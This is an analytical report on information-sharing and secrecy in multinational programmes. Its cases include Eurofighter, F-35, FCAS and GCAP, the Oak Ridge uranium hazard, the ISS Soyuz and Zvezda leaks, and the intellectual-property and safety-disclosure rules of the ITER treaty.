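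The companies issued the tender in December 1986, and two radar designs eventually remained. The British firm Ferranti led the consortium behind ECR-90. AEG of Germany led the rival group, whose MSD-2000 was developed from the American APG-65, which Germany was already buying for its Phantom fighters. Britain held that only ECR-90 met the requirement the four air forces had agreed, and Italy and Spain preferred it too. Germany cared more about cost. Its parliament had set a rigid budget, and the German company MBB would have to fit the radar into the aircraft and deal with any delay in its delivery.

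National loyalties only partly explained the dispute, since the British company GEC belonged to the German-led consortium. But some in Germany felt that Britain was taking the lead on the airframe, the engine and the radar. A joint technical review found the risks of the two radars comparable, but neither side changed its position. Then Ferranti discovered a huge fraud in an American business it had bought, and in September 1989 it announced losses of £215 million. The deadlock ended only after GEC agreed to buy Ferranti's defence business in January 1990 and Germany obtained a guarantee against extra costs. Officials signed the agreement in May, about three and a half years after the tender.

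The dispute involved secrecy in one respect, because the MSD-2000 radar relied on American data and its makers needed an agreement on how they could use it. In October 1988, officials listed that agreement among the unresolved problems. But Britain objected mainly to the radar's inadequate performance, and also to how much of the work would stay in the United States.

The defensive aids system, which detects hostile radars and missiles and tries to jam or mislead them, has a similar history. Germany stayed out of its joint development at first, mainly to save money, and joined later. Weight was also a concern. In 1986 the companies suggested treating the system's wing-tip pods as optional equipment, which would have helped keep the basic aircraft within an agreed weight limit.

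The partners keep some of the information in this system to themselves. The system needs mission data, such as the frequencies of enemy radars, to recognize threats, and each air force can prepare its own. According to a promotional article by Eurofighter, a British centre at RAF Waddington analyses what the aircraft's sensors have recorded and produces new data within hours. Britain also prepares data for other Typhoon users, but releases them only from government to government. All four countries can therefore use the same equipment without sharing everything they know about an adversary.

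The Typhoon's newest radars are separate national projects. Germany's Hensoldt leads the ECRS Mk 1, working with Spain's Indra, for the German and Spanish air forces. Leonardo's British arm developed the ECRS Mk 2 for the Royal Air Force. Britain wanted a radar that could also jam enemy radars, and Germany wanted to build up Hensoldt as a radar designer. Different requirements and industrial policy explain most of the split. Countries guard their jamming techniques closely, so secrecy may also have made a separate radar more attractive to Britain, but this is an inference.

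### Moving classified technology between partners

A British company needs an export licence even to send Typhoon parts or drawings to a partner country. The UK Government's *Open General Export Licence* (2026), dated 11 March, covers most of these exports without a separate application for each shipment. It permits a wide range of goods, including fire control equipment, coatings that make the aircraft harder to detect, countermeasures, threat databases, and the software and technology behind all of these. It does not cover complete aircraft.

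Several conditions apply all the same, even to a delivery from Lancashire to Munich:

- The Ministry of Defence must first confirm in writing that the export falls under an eligible contract.
- Goods at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above, as classified in the Project Security Instructions, need a written security plan for their transport.
- Technology sent electronically at NATO RESTRICTED or above needs suitable encryption, and the exporter must hold any necessary clearance from a government accreditation authority.
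- Any release of information must follow the procedures of NETMA and the partner nations.

The partners get easier terms than export customers such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Final delivery of classified goods to a customer needs additional security approval, and customers may receive items only for maintenance.

The licence does not show what Britain withholds from its partners, because no category on the list is closed to them outright. Even classified technology can be exported once the conditions are met. The contracts, which the partners write earlier, matter more. If no contract requires BAE to give Airbus the design data for a component, BAE has nothing to export. Even when a contract does require it, the exporter may still need other permissions, for instance under the Official Secrets Act.

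### The F-35 and its source code

The United States organized the F-35 programme differently. Foreign partners helped pay for the aircraft's development, but their companies compete for work instead of receiving a fixed share. Lockheed Martin, an American company, assembles the whole aircraft. Much of what the aircraft can do depends on its software, and the United States keeps the source code.

Britain had contributed about $2 billion to the F-35 programme, more than any other foreign partner. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology needed to operate it independently. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to use, maintain and upgrade its F-35s with "operational sovereignty", and in December Drayson signed up to the next stage of the programme.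 But in November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. Britain had obtained assurances about what it could do with the aircraft but had given up on holding the code.

Partners can still add some of their own information. Britain and Australia have prepared their F-35 mission data at a shared laboratory on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy have shared another on the same base. Partners can use these laboratories to change what the aircraft recognizes, but not the core software that processes the information. Israel negotiated more freedom than most and fitted its own electronic warfare and communications equipment.

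Eurofighter uses this difference as a selling point, saying that its own updates take hours while those for "some other aircraft" take up to 12 months. This is weak evidence about speed because it comes from the manufacturer and does not identify the rival aircraft. The difference in control is real, however, because an air force that prepares its data at home does not need access to another country's base.

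The United States still holds the F-35's source code in 2026. This became a public issue again in March 2025, when European politicians asked whether Washington could disable their aircraft remotely. The American programme office replied that there was no "kill switch". That may well be true, but a partner without the code cannot confirm it by reading the software. It has to judge from tests, experience of flying the aircraft and how much it trusts the United States. The F-35's core software is a form of black-box supply, and a partner country's safety regulator faces the same limits as its air force.

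### Design leadership in FCAS

France has more than once been unwilling to take part in a fighter programme it did not lead. It was one of the five original partners in the talks that produced Eurofighter. In July 1983 the head of Britain's defence sales organization warned that France would want to lead the airframe design and supply the engine. He pointed out that the Anglo-French Jaguar had gone ahead under French design leadership, while France had pulled out of the British-led Tornado. France left the Eurofighter talks in August 1985 and built the Rafale.

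According to Ritchie, one attraction of the joint project for France had been access to its partners' technology, particularly Rolls-Royce engines. A company can want that access and still be reluctant to share its own technology. The same problem affected the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain later joined. Dassault, the French manufacturer of the Rafale, was nominally to lead on the fighter, but its partner Airbus represented both Germany and Spain.

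The partners also argued about background confidential information, the know-how and trade secrets that a supplier had before or outside the joint project and builds into its component. Germany did not want to pay for an aircraft that its own industry could not understand or modify. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, objected to sharing this information. In March 2021 he asked French senators what would protect Dassault from its competitors if he handed over the company's existing knowledge and the governments cancelled the programme two years later.

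The governments did cancel the fighter, though it took five years rather than two. Citing two German officials, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that Chancellor Merz and President Macron had concluded in early June 2026 that they could not break the deadlock. He describes disputes over control and technical specifications, and governments that wanted different aircraft. Merz had said that Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The quarrel over existing know-how had made cooperation harder, but there is little sign that settling it would have saved the fighter. A German official told AFP that the network linking aircraft and drones would continue, according to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026).

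Trappier's worry soon looked reasonable. In the same week, Dassault's former partner Airbus became a likely competitor when it and seven other companies announced Team Gen 6, a group formed to build a new fighter (Space War, *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). By October, Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) had reported that a German defence ministry paper recommended working with Sweden and Spain rather than Britain.

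### Italy's complaint about GCAP

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a rival fighter in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with the other two. He called this selfish and said Italy had been more open. The British defence ministry rejected the accusation. Crosetto did not publicly name a component Britain had refused to explain, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was describing a specific refusal or pressing Britain in a negotiation.

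Italy stayed in the programme, and in July 2026 the three countries awarded an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion to Edgewing, a joint venture of BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) attributes the preceding delay to Britain, which took months to find its share of the money, annoying Japan, which wants the aircraft by 2035. Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin in October, the first of three (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

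Edgewing is due to remain the design authority for the aircraft's whole life. This arrangement is simpler than Eurofighter's, where each company looks after its own systems. It does not guarantee everyone access to everything, because separate groups of companies from the three countries will handle the electronics and the engine, and Edgewing will have to obtain data from them.

Germany could still join GCAP. Kington's *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (2026) reports that the head of Leonardo said in June that a new partner would bring money and know-how, but warned about the timing. Airbus has looked into possible roles but does not want to be a junior partner, according to *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026). A company that joins after the others have divided up the systems has less choice about which ones it designs, and therefore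 which ones it will know about.

### What workshare costs, and why governments pay

In the 1970s a French official named Delpeche proposed a rule of thumb for joint projects. If one country could develop a system for cost *C* in time *T*, *n* countries together will spend *C* × √*n* and take *T* × ∛*n*. Four partners double the total cost and take about 59 per cent longer, but if they split the cost equally, each pays half of what it would have paid alone.

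British forecasts from 1988 fit this surprisingly well. Ritchie quotes a ministry paper that put Britain's share of Eurofighter development at £1.8 billion, against £2.75 billion for a national design called P120. If £1.8 billion was a third of the total, the four countries expected to spend about £5.5 billion, twice the cost of P120. This is only a rough check, because the British figure may have included some purely national work and the ministry was arguing for the joint aircraft. Still, it suggests that a joint project can cost each member less than a national one even when it costs much more in total.

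Estimates of the waste vary widely. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite one estimate that strict workshare adds 33 to 100 per cent to costs, and another that a joint aircraft costs up to 96 per cent more than an equivalent national one. Nobody has built the same fighter both ways, so all such figures depend on what the author thinks a national programme would have cost.

Some duplication is easier to see, as in final assembly. Eurofighter's *The Programme* lists a line in each country, at Warton, Manching, Turin and Getafe. Workers get faster with practice, and by one estimate the hours needed per Typhoon fall by 15 per cent each time total output doubles. A single line building 620 aircraft would double its output twice more than a line building 155. If four equal lines shared no experience, the last aircraft on each would therefore take about 38 per cent more hours than the last aircraft on the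 single line. The real penalty is smaller because the lines do share experience and each major section of the aircraft comes from one place.

Coordination takes time as well. The partner companies planned 585 meetings in one year and held 796. Upgrade contracts can take up to two years to finalize, and a new capability can take up to seven years to get from idea to aircraft. The Independent's *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* reported an NAO finding that delay would cost Britain another £104 million to keep older aircraft flying until the new one was ready.

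British development costs had more than doubled to £6.7 billion by 2011, and the cost of each aircraft had risen by 75 per cent (Smulian, 2011, *Typhoon aircraft overspend slammed*). Workshare cannot explain all of these increases. Britain had cut its order by 72 aircraft, which spread the fixed costs over fewer machines, and national fighter programmes overrun too.

Governments reply that a cheaper aircraft would not give them what they want, because in wartime a country needs to be able to repair and supply its own forces, and it cannot rebuild a lost industry in a few months. Workshare can also create skills where there were none. In 1988 a British ambassador described the proposed Spanish engine factory as a green field. Rolls-Royce then formed a joint venture, ITP, with the Spanish company SENER to make Spain's share of the engine, so Britain was in effect training a partner to keep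 it in the programme.

PwC Strategy& estimated that the programme had supported an average of 47,300 jobs a year over roughly the previous decade and added €52.5 billion to the four economies. These are gross figures that do not subtract what the same engineers and public money might have produced elsewhere, and the study served a consortium hoping for new orders. The argument about skills is stronger than the one about growth, because few other projects would have kept fighter designers in work.

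A country that makes its own parts for a joint fighter gains only partial sovereignty, because it cannot sell the aircraft without its partners' agreement. Germany long objected to selling more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia, and RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) notes that the Saudis would have learned to worry about their supply of spare parts.

Sharing knowledge may bring larger gains than dividing up production. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* put the British ministry's return on joint research at five to one, and valued the knowledge gained from information exchange at about £280 million a year, at minimal cost. Partners who withhold technology give up some of this benefit.

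### Who certifies the aircraft

Each of the four Eurofighter countries has a military airworthiness authority that decides whether its own air force may fly the aircraft. Britain's is the Military Aviation Authority, part of the defence ministry. Civil aviation regulators do not certify fighters, and none of the organizations that run Eurofighter acts as a single safety authority for all four countries. The companies issue a certificate of conformance with every piece of equipment, but it certifies only that the item meets its specification, and two items that each meet their specifications can still be dangerous together.

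European states have drawn up common military airworthiness requirements for new designs, based closely on the rules for civil aircraft. The company responsible for the design first agrees with the authority on a list of safety requirements. It then declares that the design complies and supplies evidence for each requirement, such as calculations, test results and failure analyses. The authority does not normally receive every drawing, but it may ask to review any report, inspect the company and watch tests. The company must arrange similar access to its partners and subcontractors.

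A regulator following these rules can look further into a component when the summary does not satisfy it, but this works best for components made in its own country. The German authority can visit the factory that makes a German fuselage section and read the stress calculations. For British electronics, it depends on what BAE can pass on under the contract and the security rules, or on the judgement of its British counterpart. National authorities often recognize one another's work, which saves time and protects secrets, but the German authority is then relying on a British examination of data it may never have seen.

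## Accidents and disputes when safety information stays with one partner

When one Eurofighter country accepts another's examination of a component, someone with the full data has at least looked at it. By contrast, workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944 did not know what made the material they handled dangerous, and the scientists who knew had not seen how the workers handled it.

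### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, 1944–1945

Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the bomb, raising the share of uranium-235, the form whose nuclei split most readily. General Groves's officers restricted what its staff and the bomb designers at Los Alamos could tell each other. This restriction applied within one country's programme rather than between partner states. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating two forms of uranium, but not how the bomb would work.

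When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually releases two or three new neutrons. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest quantity of uranium for which that happens. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal has a critical mass of about 50 kilograms. In a water solution, less than a kilogram can be enough, because the hydrogen in water slows neutrons down, and a slow neutron is several hundred times as likely as a fast one to split a uranium-235 nucleus in its path. Los Alamos's first small reactor, a steel sphere filled with uranium solution, started up in May 1944 with about 565 grams of uranium-235.

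Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young theorist, gave the best-known account of the Oak Ridge hazard in a 1975 lecture. He recalled that the chemists at Oak Ridge were having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, over the army's objections. There he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they meant to handle the enriched product the same way, and they saw no reason not to. They were practising with ordinary uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction when dissolved in ordinary water in any quantity, so their practice gave no warning of the hazard.

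The army had considered the danger and dismissed it. According to Feynman, its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and were sure that the plant would never hold that much, but they did not know about the effect of water. In a blog retelling, RobertLovesPi's *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked*, the officers gave the plant a limit on the uranium-235 in any one place without explaining the reason. The versions differ on whether the staff had a limit to follow, but in both, the officers knew a number and not the physics behind it, so they could not tell whether it held for a solution.

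Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. Meanwhile, Robert Christy's group calculated how much could safely collect in one place in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than he had expected. Segrè had counted the boxes in one storeroom but missed others on the far side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so a safe limit had to include both stacks.

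Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if anyone objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the hazard worked. Feynman got permission and explained to the engineers how neutrons behave, why water matters and which materials absorb neutrons. The remedies were simple, mainly adding cadmium to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart, and did not require anyone to learn the bomb's design. Still, anyone who knew how much dry enriched uranium was safe in one box could guess roughly how much a weapon needs.

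Feynman told this story thirty years later, partly to entertain, and he had not been with Segrè on the first tour, so the dialogue deserves little weight. The physics does not depend on his memory. A solution that starts a chain reaction can kill people nearby with radiation, but it heats up, bubbles and spreads apart long before it could explode like a bomb, so the physics does not support the blog's title.

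Workers who understand the hazard can still have an accident. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a history by the Y-12 plant, mentions two other facilities in Oak Ridge that were running critical-mass experiments before 1950. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution ran unnoticed into a drum at Y-12, and the resulting chain reaction irradiated eight people.

### What the space station's partners must share

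The governments behind the International Space Station agreed how to exchange technical data before they launched the first module. Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States and member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) concluded their agreement on 29 January 1998, according to the Canadian statute that implements it. The Japanese space agency (JAXA) publishes the relevant text as *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*.

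Each partner must transfer the technical data that "both parties to any transfer" consider necessary for the work the recipient has taken on. The supplier's national laws can override this duty. The restrictions a supplier may attach depend on the kind of data.

| Data | Restrictions the supplier may attach |
|---|---|
| Data for interface, integration and safety | Normally none |
| Detailed design, manufacturing and processing data, and software, needed for those same purposes | The supplier may mark them as export-controlled or proprietary. The mark can limit use to station work and forbid passing them on without written permission |
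| Classified data | Both sides must agree to the transfer, and the supplier may insist on a security agreement first |

Suppose NASA engineers want to know how a Russian factory welded part of a hull. A drawing that shows where the hull meets the next module is interface data, which Russia should normally hand over unmarked. The welding records are manufacturing data. If NASA needs them for safety, Russia must still transfer them, but it can mark them to stop NASA from giving them to an American firm that builds its own spacecraft. ITER also has a safety exception, though its rules work differently.

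Article 19 still lets a reluctant partner withhold some information. It covers only data that both sides consider necessary, so Russia could decline to share the full welding records if it thought a summary was enough, and the article designates no one to settle the disagreement. Other parts of the agreement provide for consultation, and for arbitration if the partners concerned agree to it. The main duty does not cover exchanges between companies, which hold much of the detailed knowledge, and governments promise only their best efforts to speed up approvals. Data sent to ESA count as sent to all its participating states and their contractors unless the supplier specifies otherwise, which might make a cautious supplier hesitate.

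The safety review depends on this exchange. NASA sets overall safety requirements for the station, and each partner has to show that its own modules meet them. Bilateral memoranda contain the details, and the ESA/NASA memorandum has an article on safety. The supplier writes a hazard report for each danger it identifies, listing the possible causes, the design features or procedures that control them, and the tests or analyses that show the controls work. A panel of safety engineers questions the supplier about each report early in the design, when the design is nearly complete, and before flight.

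For hazards that could kill the crew, the usual rule is that no combination of two failures may cause them. Designers can meet this rule by adding spare valves or computers, but they can't duplicate structures such as a module's hull. For those they rely on strength margins, known materials and inspection, so the reviewer has to trust the supplier's stress calculations or ask to see them.

After launch, each International Space Station partner assesses and certifies the structures of its own segments. NASA officials told auditors in 2024 that they were confident in the process that Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, uses, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024).

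### The hole in a Soyuz spacecraft

At the end of August 2018, controllers noticed that air pressure was falling on the International Space Station. The crew traced the leak to a hole about two millimetres wide in the Russian Soyuz spacecraft that had brought three of them up and would take them home. They sealed it with epoxy. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, soon said publicly that someone with an unsteady hand had drilled the hole, but left open whether this had happened on the ground or in orbit.

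The difference mattered to NASA because every astronaut then reached the station in a Soyuz. If a factory worker had drilled the hole and hidden it, other spacecraft might have the same flaw. By early October the leak was straining relations, according to the headline of Reisinger (2018), *NASA Issues Statement on Small ISS Leak Causing Problems With Russia*. NASA said in its statement that ruling out a manufacturing defect would make the hole an isolated problem. It relied on Russian media reports of Rogozin's comments for the claim that Russia had ruled one out.

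Two cosmonauts cut through the spacecraft's outer insulation in December 2018 and took samples around the hole. The damaged compartment then burned up on reentry, as it does on every Soyuz flight, so NASA could not examine it. In September 2019 Rogozin told a young audience in Russia that Roscosmos knew what had happened and would not say. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said the Russians had told him nothing. In 2021 a Russian news agency reported an anonymous official's suggestion that an American astronaut had drilled the hole, which NASA rejected. Russia has still not published the cause.

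Read plainly, Article 19 gave NASA a good claim to the findings, at least those relevant to the safety of later flights. Russia could have handed over the factory's records marked as proprietary. It might instead have replied to a request that national law protected the findings as part of a criminal inquiry, or that the repair had already made the crew safe. The agreement gave NASA no practical way to check either answer, and NASA could hardly stop using the Soyuz when it had no other way to send people into space.

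### The air leak in Zvezda

Zvezda, a Russian module launched in July 2000, has a short tunnel at its rear that leads to a docking port. The tunnel has leaked since 2019, and cosmonauts found the first crack, about four centimetres long, in October 2020. Below, the figures up to 2024 come from NTD's *NASA Flags Cracks in International Space Station Tunnel*, and those for June 2026 come from NASA.

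| Date | Air lost per day |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.2 lb (0.5 kg) |
| February 2024 | 2.4 lb (1.1 kg) |
| April 2024 | 3.7 lb (1.7 kg) |
| Early June 2026 | 2 lb (0.9 kg) |

The station can replace these amounts of air, but there is greater worry about the metal around the cracks. NASA scores risks from one to five for both likelihood and impact, and by August 2024 the leak had a five on both. Yet officials of both agencies told the auditors that the leak posed no immediate risk to the station's structure. SpaceNews reported that when the audit came out, NASA played down the concern and said the leak rate had recently fallen.

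Roscosmos did share information about this leak, giving NASA metal and weld samples and its own investigation reports. But in 2024 Bob Cabana, the chair of a NASA advisory committee, said the two agencies disagreed about the cause. Russian engineers thought tiny vibrations had probably fatigued the metal. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure, mechanical loads and stresses already present in the metal, according to Behind the Black's *NASA reveals that it and Russia disagree about the danger*. NASA feared the tunnel could fail catastrophically, but the Russian team did not consider that realistic.

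NASA and Roscosmos also disagreed about when to close the hatch to the tunnel permanently. Roscosmos was confident that it could do so before the leak became untenable, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the agencies had not agreed what leak rate would count as untenable. Permanent closure would leave the station with one fewer port for unloading cargo, and the station would need more propellant to hold its orbit and orientation. Without an agreed limit, the agencies could end up in the same dispute each time the leak rate rose.

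In January 2026 NASA reported that the pressure in the tunnel was steady (Ars Technica, *After half a decade, the Russian space station segment stopped leaking*). On 1 May the pressure was falling again (Starlust, *Russian segment of the International Space Station has begun leaking again*). According to Refractor, Roscosmos then proposed to repair the hull with a drill, dropped the idea when NASA objected, and decided instead to saw off a load-bearing bracket so that cosmonauts could reach a suspected crack.

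NASA thought that cutting the bracket could weaken the structure around it. On 5 June it sent five of the crew into a docked SpaceX capsule, ready to leave. Roscosmos paused the repair to take more measurements, and the alert ended after an hour and a half (allAfrica, *Cracks in the International Space Station Are Causing Air Leaks*, 2026). NASA could not settle the engineering dispute or forbid the work, but it could decide where its own astronauts would be during it. As a similar precaution, it had already been closing the hatch to the American side whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel (Scientific American, 2026).

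Reports that the problem was over proved premature. In August, Dexter's *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* (2026) said the leak had stopped, which NASA confirmed. On 29 October, the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied that anyone was mothballing the Zvezda module, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). By November, Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* described a decision by the partners to keep the tunnel permanently closed.

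The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bakanov's deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said that Roscosmos holds the tunnel at 200 to 250 millimetres of mercury, between a quarter and a third of normal air pressure. This slows the leak and eases the load on the walls, but people cannot work there in ordinary clothes. Fuel can still flow through the port, and a docked ship can still push the station with its engines. The crew could not use the tunnel to unload cargo, so on 26 November the supply ship Progress MS-36 docked at another Russian module, Rassvet (Wicho (2026), in *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera*).

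### Missing rights, missing data and disagreement

These cases went wrong for different reasons, and a remedy for one would have done little for another.

| Case | Right to the data | Data in hand | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | None | No | A rule entitling those exposed to a hazard, or someone acting for them, to understand it |
| Soyuz hole | Probably | Not by Bridenstine's account | A deadline, and a consequence for missing it |
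| Zvezda leak | Yes | To a large extent | A limit agreed in advance, and somebody with the power to apply it |

The Quebec Agreement gave the Combined Policy Committee a broad right to information, but this did not help the staff at Oak Ridge because the committee's members did not visit the storerooms. A right to data improves safety only if it belongs to someone close enough to the equipment to know what to ask. Segrè had come to discuss measurements and noticed the danger only because he saw the container go past.

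A right to safety information is also of little use if enforcing it would do the holder too much harm. The EU's accreditation board can refuse to let a satellite fly, which gives suppliers a reason to answer its questions. NASA's only comparable threat in 2018 would have been to keep its astronauts on the ground.

More disclosure might have narrowed the dispute over Zvezda, but probably would not have ended it. Engineers can read the same weld report and judge the risk differently, and Roscosmos had more to lose from closing a Russian port. Outsiders may also mistake withheld information for disagreement, because a partner that holds back an awkward test result can describe the resulting dispute as an honest difference of opinion. The exchange of samples and reports makes such withholding less likely for Zvezda, but does not prove that NASA has seen everything.

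These three cases don't establish how dangerous compartments are, because they don't provide accident rates for shielded components or for comparable open ones. Joint programmes have run thousands of sealed parts without incident, and such uneventful compartments are rarely written about. Accidents may also be missing from the record, because a government that hides a component may hide the report on its failure as well. If Segrè had not visited Oak Ridge, there might have been an accident there that investigators blamed on careless handling. The dispute over Zvezda is well documented partly because Russia shared enough information for NASA to disagree with.

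## ITER: components supplied in kind and the safety exception to secrecy

No higher authority could settle the dispute between NASA and Roscosmos over Zvezda. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, is subject to such an authority because French nuclear law applies to the whole machine. Its founding treaty also covers cases where a regulator needs information that a supplier wants to keep secret.

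ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber surrounded by magnets. Its operators will heat deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees Celsius, so that their nuclei fuse and release energy. They aim to produce 500 megawatts, ten times the power they use to heat the fuel, for more than six minutes. Tritium is radioactive, and neutrons from the reaction make the surrounding metal radioactive too, so France regulates ITER as a nuclear installation.

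### How seven members supply one machine

China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the ITER treaty in November 2006. The EU takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1 per cent. They contribute mostly in kind, by supplying buildings, parts and whole systems.

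Each member has a Domestic Agency, a separate legal body with its own staff and budget. The ITER Organization, which will run the reactor, defines a component and signs a procurement arrangement with the supplying member's agency. The agency hires manufacturers, who may hire subcontractors. The ITER Organization receives the finished component, installs it and has to show that it works. It is the design authority for the whole machine, but it usually has no contract with the company that made a given part.

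Several members often make parts of the same system. The vacuum vessel, a steel chamber, consists of nine 440-tonne sectors, according to figures ITER presented at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Europe makes five and South Korea four. Korea was originally due to make two but took over two more from Europe in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, workers join it to magnets and a heat shield to form a module. Hoist Magazine described one module with Indian shielding inside its double wall, a Russian port at the top and two Japanese magnet coils. Korean tools turned it upright, and cranes from the European agency lifted it.

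The treaty entitles the members to an equal share of the scientific and technological benefits, and a member that hopes to build fusion power stations wants its own companies to have made the difficult parts. Ordering all nine sectors from one factory would probably have been cheaper, but as with workshare in fighter programmes, the members accept some duplication to get that experience. Duplication also gives ITER a fallback that the Eurofighter partners lack for most of their equipment. Because both Korea and Europe can make vessel sectors, Korea could take on two of Europe's.

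### Who may use the knowledge in a component

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) includes an Annex on Information and Intellectual Property that classifies knowledge by its origin. Generated intellectual property is what members, their companies or the ITER Organization produce in the course of ITER work. Background intellectual property is what they had before the treaty or developed outside it. The annex gives others weaker rights to background property than to generated property, and the weakest rights to confidential background property, such as trade secrets.

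| Knowledge that a member or its company puts into a component | ITER Organization | Other members, for publicly funded fusion research | Other members, for commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated property | Free, irrevocable licence | Free, irrevocable licence | The owner must offer a licence, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else |
| Background property that is not confidential | Free, irrevocable licence if ITER needs it | The same | Best efforts to supply the component on reasonable terms or license the knowledge |
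| Background confidential information | Free, irrevocable licence to use it if ITER needs it | Best efforts to sell a licence or the component | Best efforts to supply the component on reasonable terms or license the knowledge |

The ITER Organization's web page *Intellectual property* states that know-how arising from ITER contracts must be available to all signatories. This is accurate for generated property but not for older know-how, such as a heat treatment that a steelmaker perfected in the 1990s and now uses on a part for ITER.

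The difference gives companies a reason to describe as much as possible as background. To try to prevent this, the ITER Organization requires a prospective contractor to declare its background property before a Domestic Agency awards the contract, according to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* by Grammatico (2013), one of the organization's legal advisers. The contractor can change the declaration later only with a justification that the ITER Organization accepts. Once work has started, the contractor cannot declare its reports confidential on the ground that they contain trade secrets.

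The rule makes a company reveal how much it will keep secret before it has the contract, when the buyer can still choose someone else. It works less well for components that nobody has made before, since a manufacturer may not know in advance which of its techniques it will need. A cautious company could also declare almost everything. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database of declarations and licences, where the agencies can see what others have declared. Specialists from each agency have met every year since 2009 to discuss such matters.

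### The safety ground in Article 4.2.3

Article 4.2.3 of the annex covers background confidential information that ITER itself needs. The member that supplied the component must ensure that the ITER Organization has a free and irrevocable licence to use the information if any of these grounds applies:

- ITER needs it to build, operate, use or integrate technology for research and development at its facilities.
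- ITER needs it to maintain or repair the item.
- The ITER Council, on which all seven members sit, decided that it was necessary before any public procurement.
- ITER needs it "for safety, for quality assurance and quality control reasons as required by regulatory authorities".

Article 4.2.4, which covers what the other members can obtain, repeats the first three grounds almost word for word and omits the fourth. It also imposes a weaker duty, since the supplying member need only use its best efforts either to license the information commercially or to sell the same item, and it can charge in either case. The treaty therefore allows black-box supply, because a member that does not want to explain its component can offer to sell more units instead.

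The missing safety ground matters only when ITER needs the information for no other reason. For example, a Japanese company might supply a tritium pipe seal made from a polymer that it developed years before ITER, and keep the recipe secret. ITER's technicians can fit the seal, use it and replace it with another from the same company without knowing the recipe. But if the French regulator asks how the seal will behave after ten years of radiation, they may need the recipe to answer. Japan must then ensure that the ITER Organization can use it. China and the United States get no claim to the recipe under Article 4.2.4, because only the safety ground applied.

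The other members could still use Article 4.2.5, on commercial fusion, which covers background information whether or not ITER needs it. But that article also requires only best efforts, and Japan could comply by selling them seals on reasonable terms. Answering the regulator's question therefore weakens Japan's position with the other members very little. This is the most useful feature of the annex for anyone designing a similar project, because a supplier has less reason to resist a safety review if its competitors gain nothing from it.

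The safety ground is also stronger than the data clause in the space station agreement, because that clause required both sides to consider the data necessary, while at ITER the regulator's requirement is enough. What counts as a requirement is less clear. A condition in a formal decision plainly does, but a supplier might argue that an inspector's informal question does not. The annex also sets no deadline for handing over the information.

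The annex's definitions also limit its rules on protecting and sharing confidential know-how to know-how "in written or otherwise documented form". If an experienced welder can tell from the look of the molten metal when to slow down, but nobody has documented this, the ITER Organization has no licence to it. A safety reviewer might learn more by watching that welder than by reading the company's manual.

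### Marking, confidentiality and compensation

To protect the supplier, background confidential information given to the ITER Organization must be clearly marked as confidential and covered by a confidentiality arrangement. The ITER Organization may use it only for the purposes listed in Article 4.2.3. In the seal example, an ITER engineer could use the recipe to predict how the polymer ages, but could not pass it to a colleague designing a cheaper seal for another reactor.

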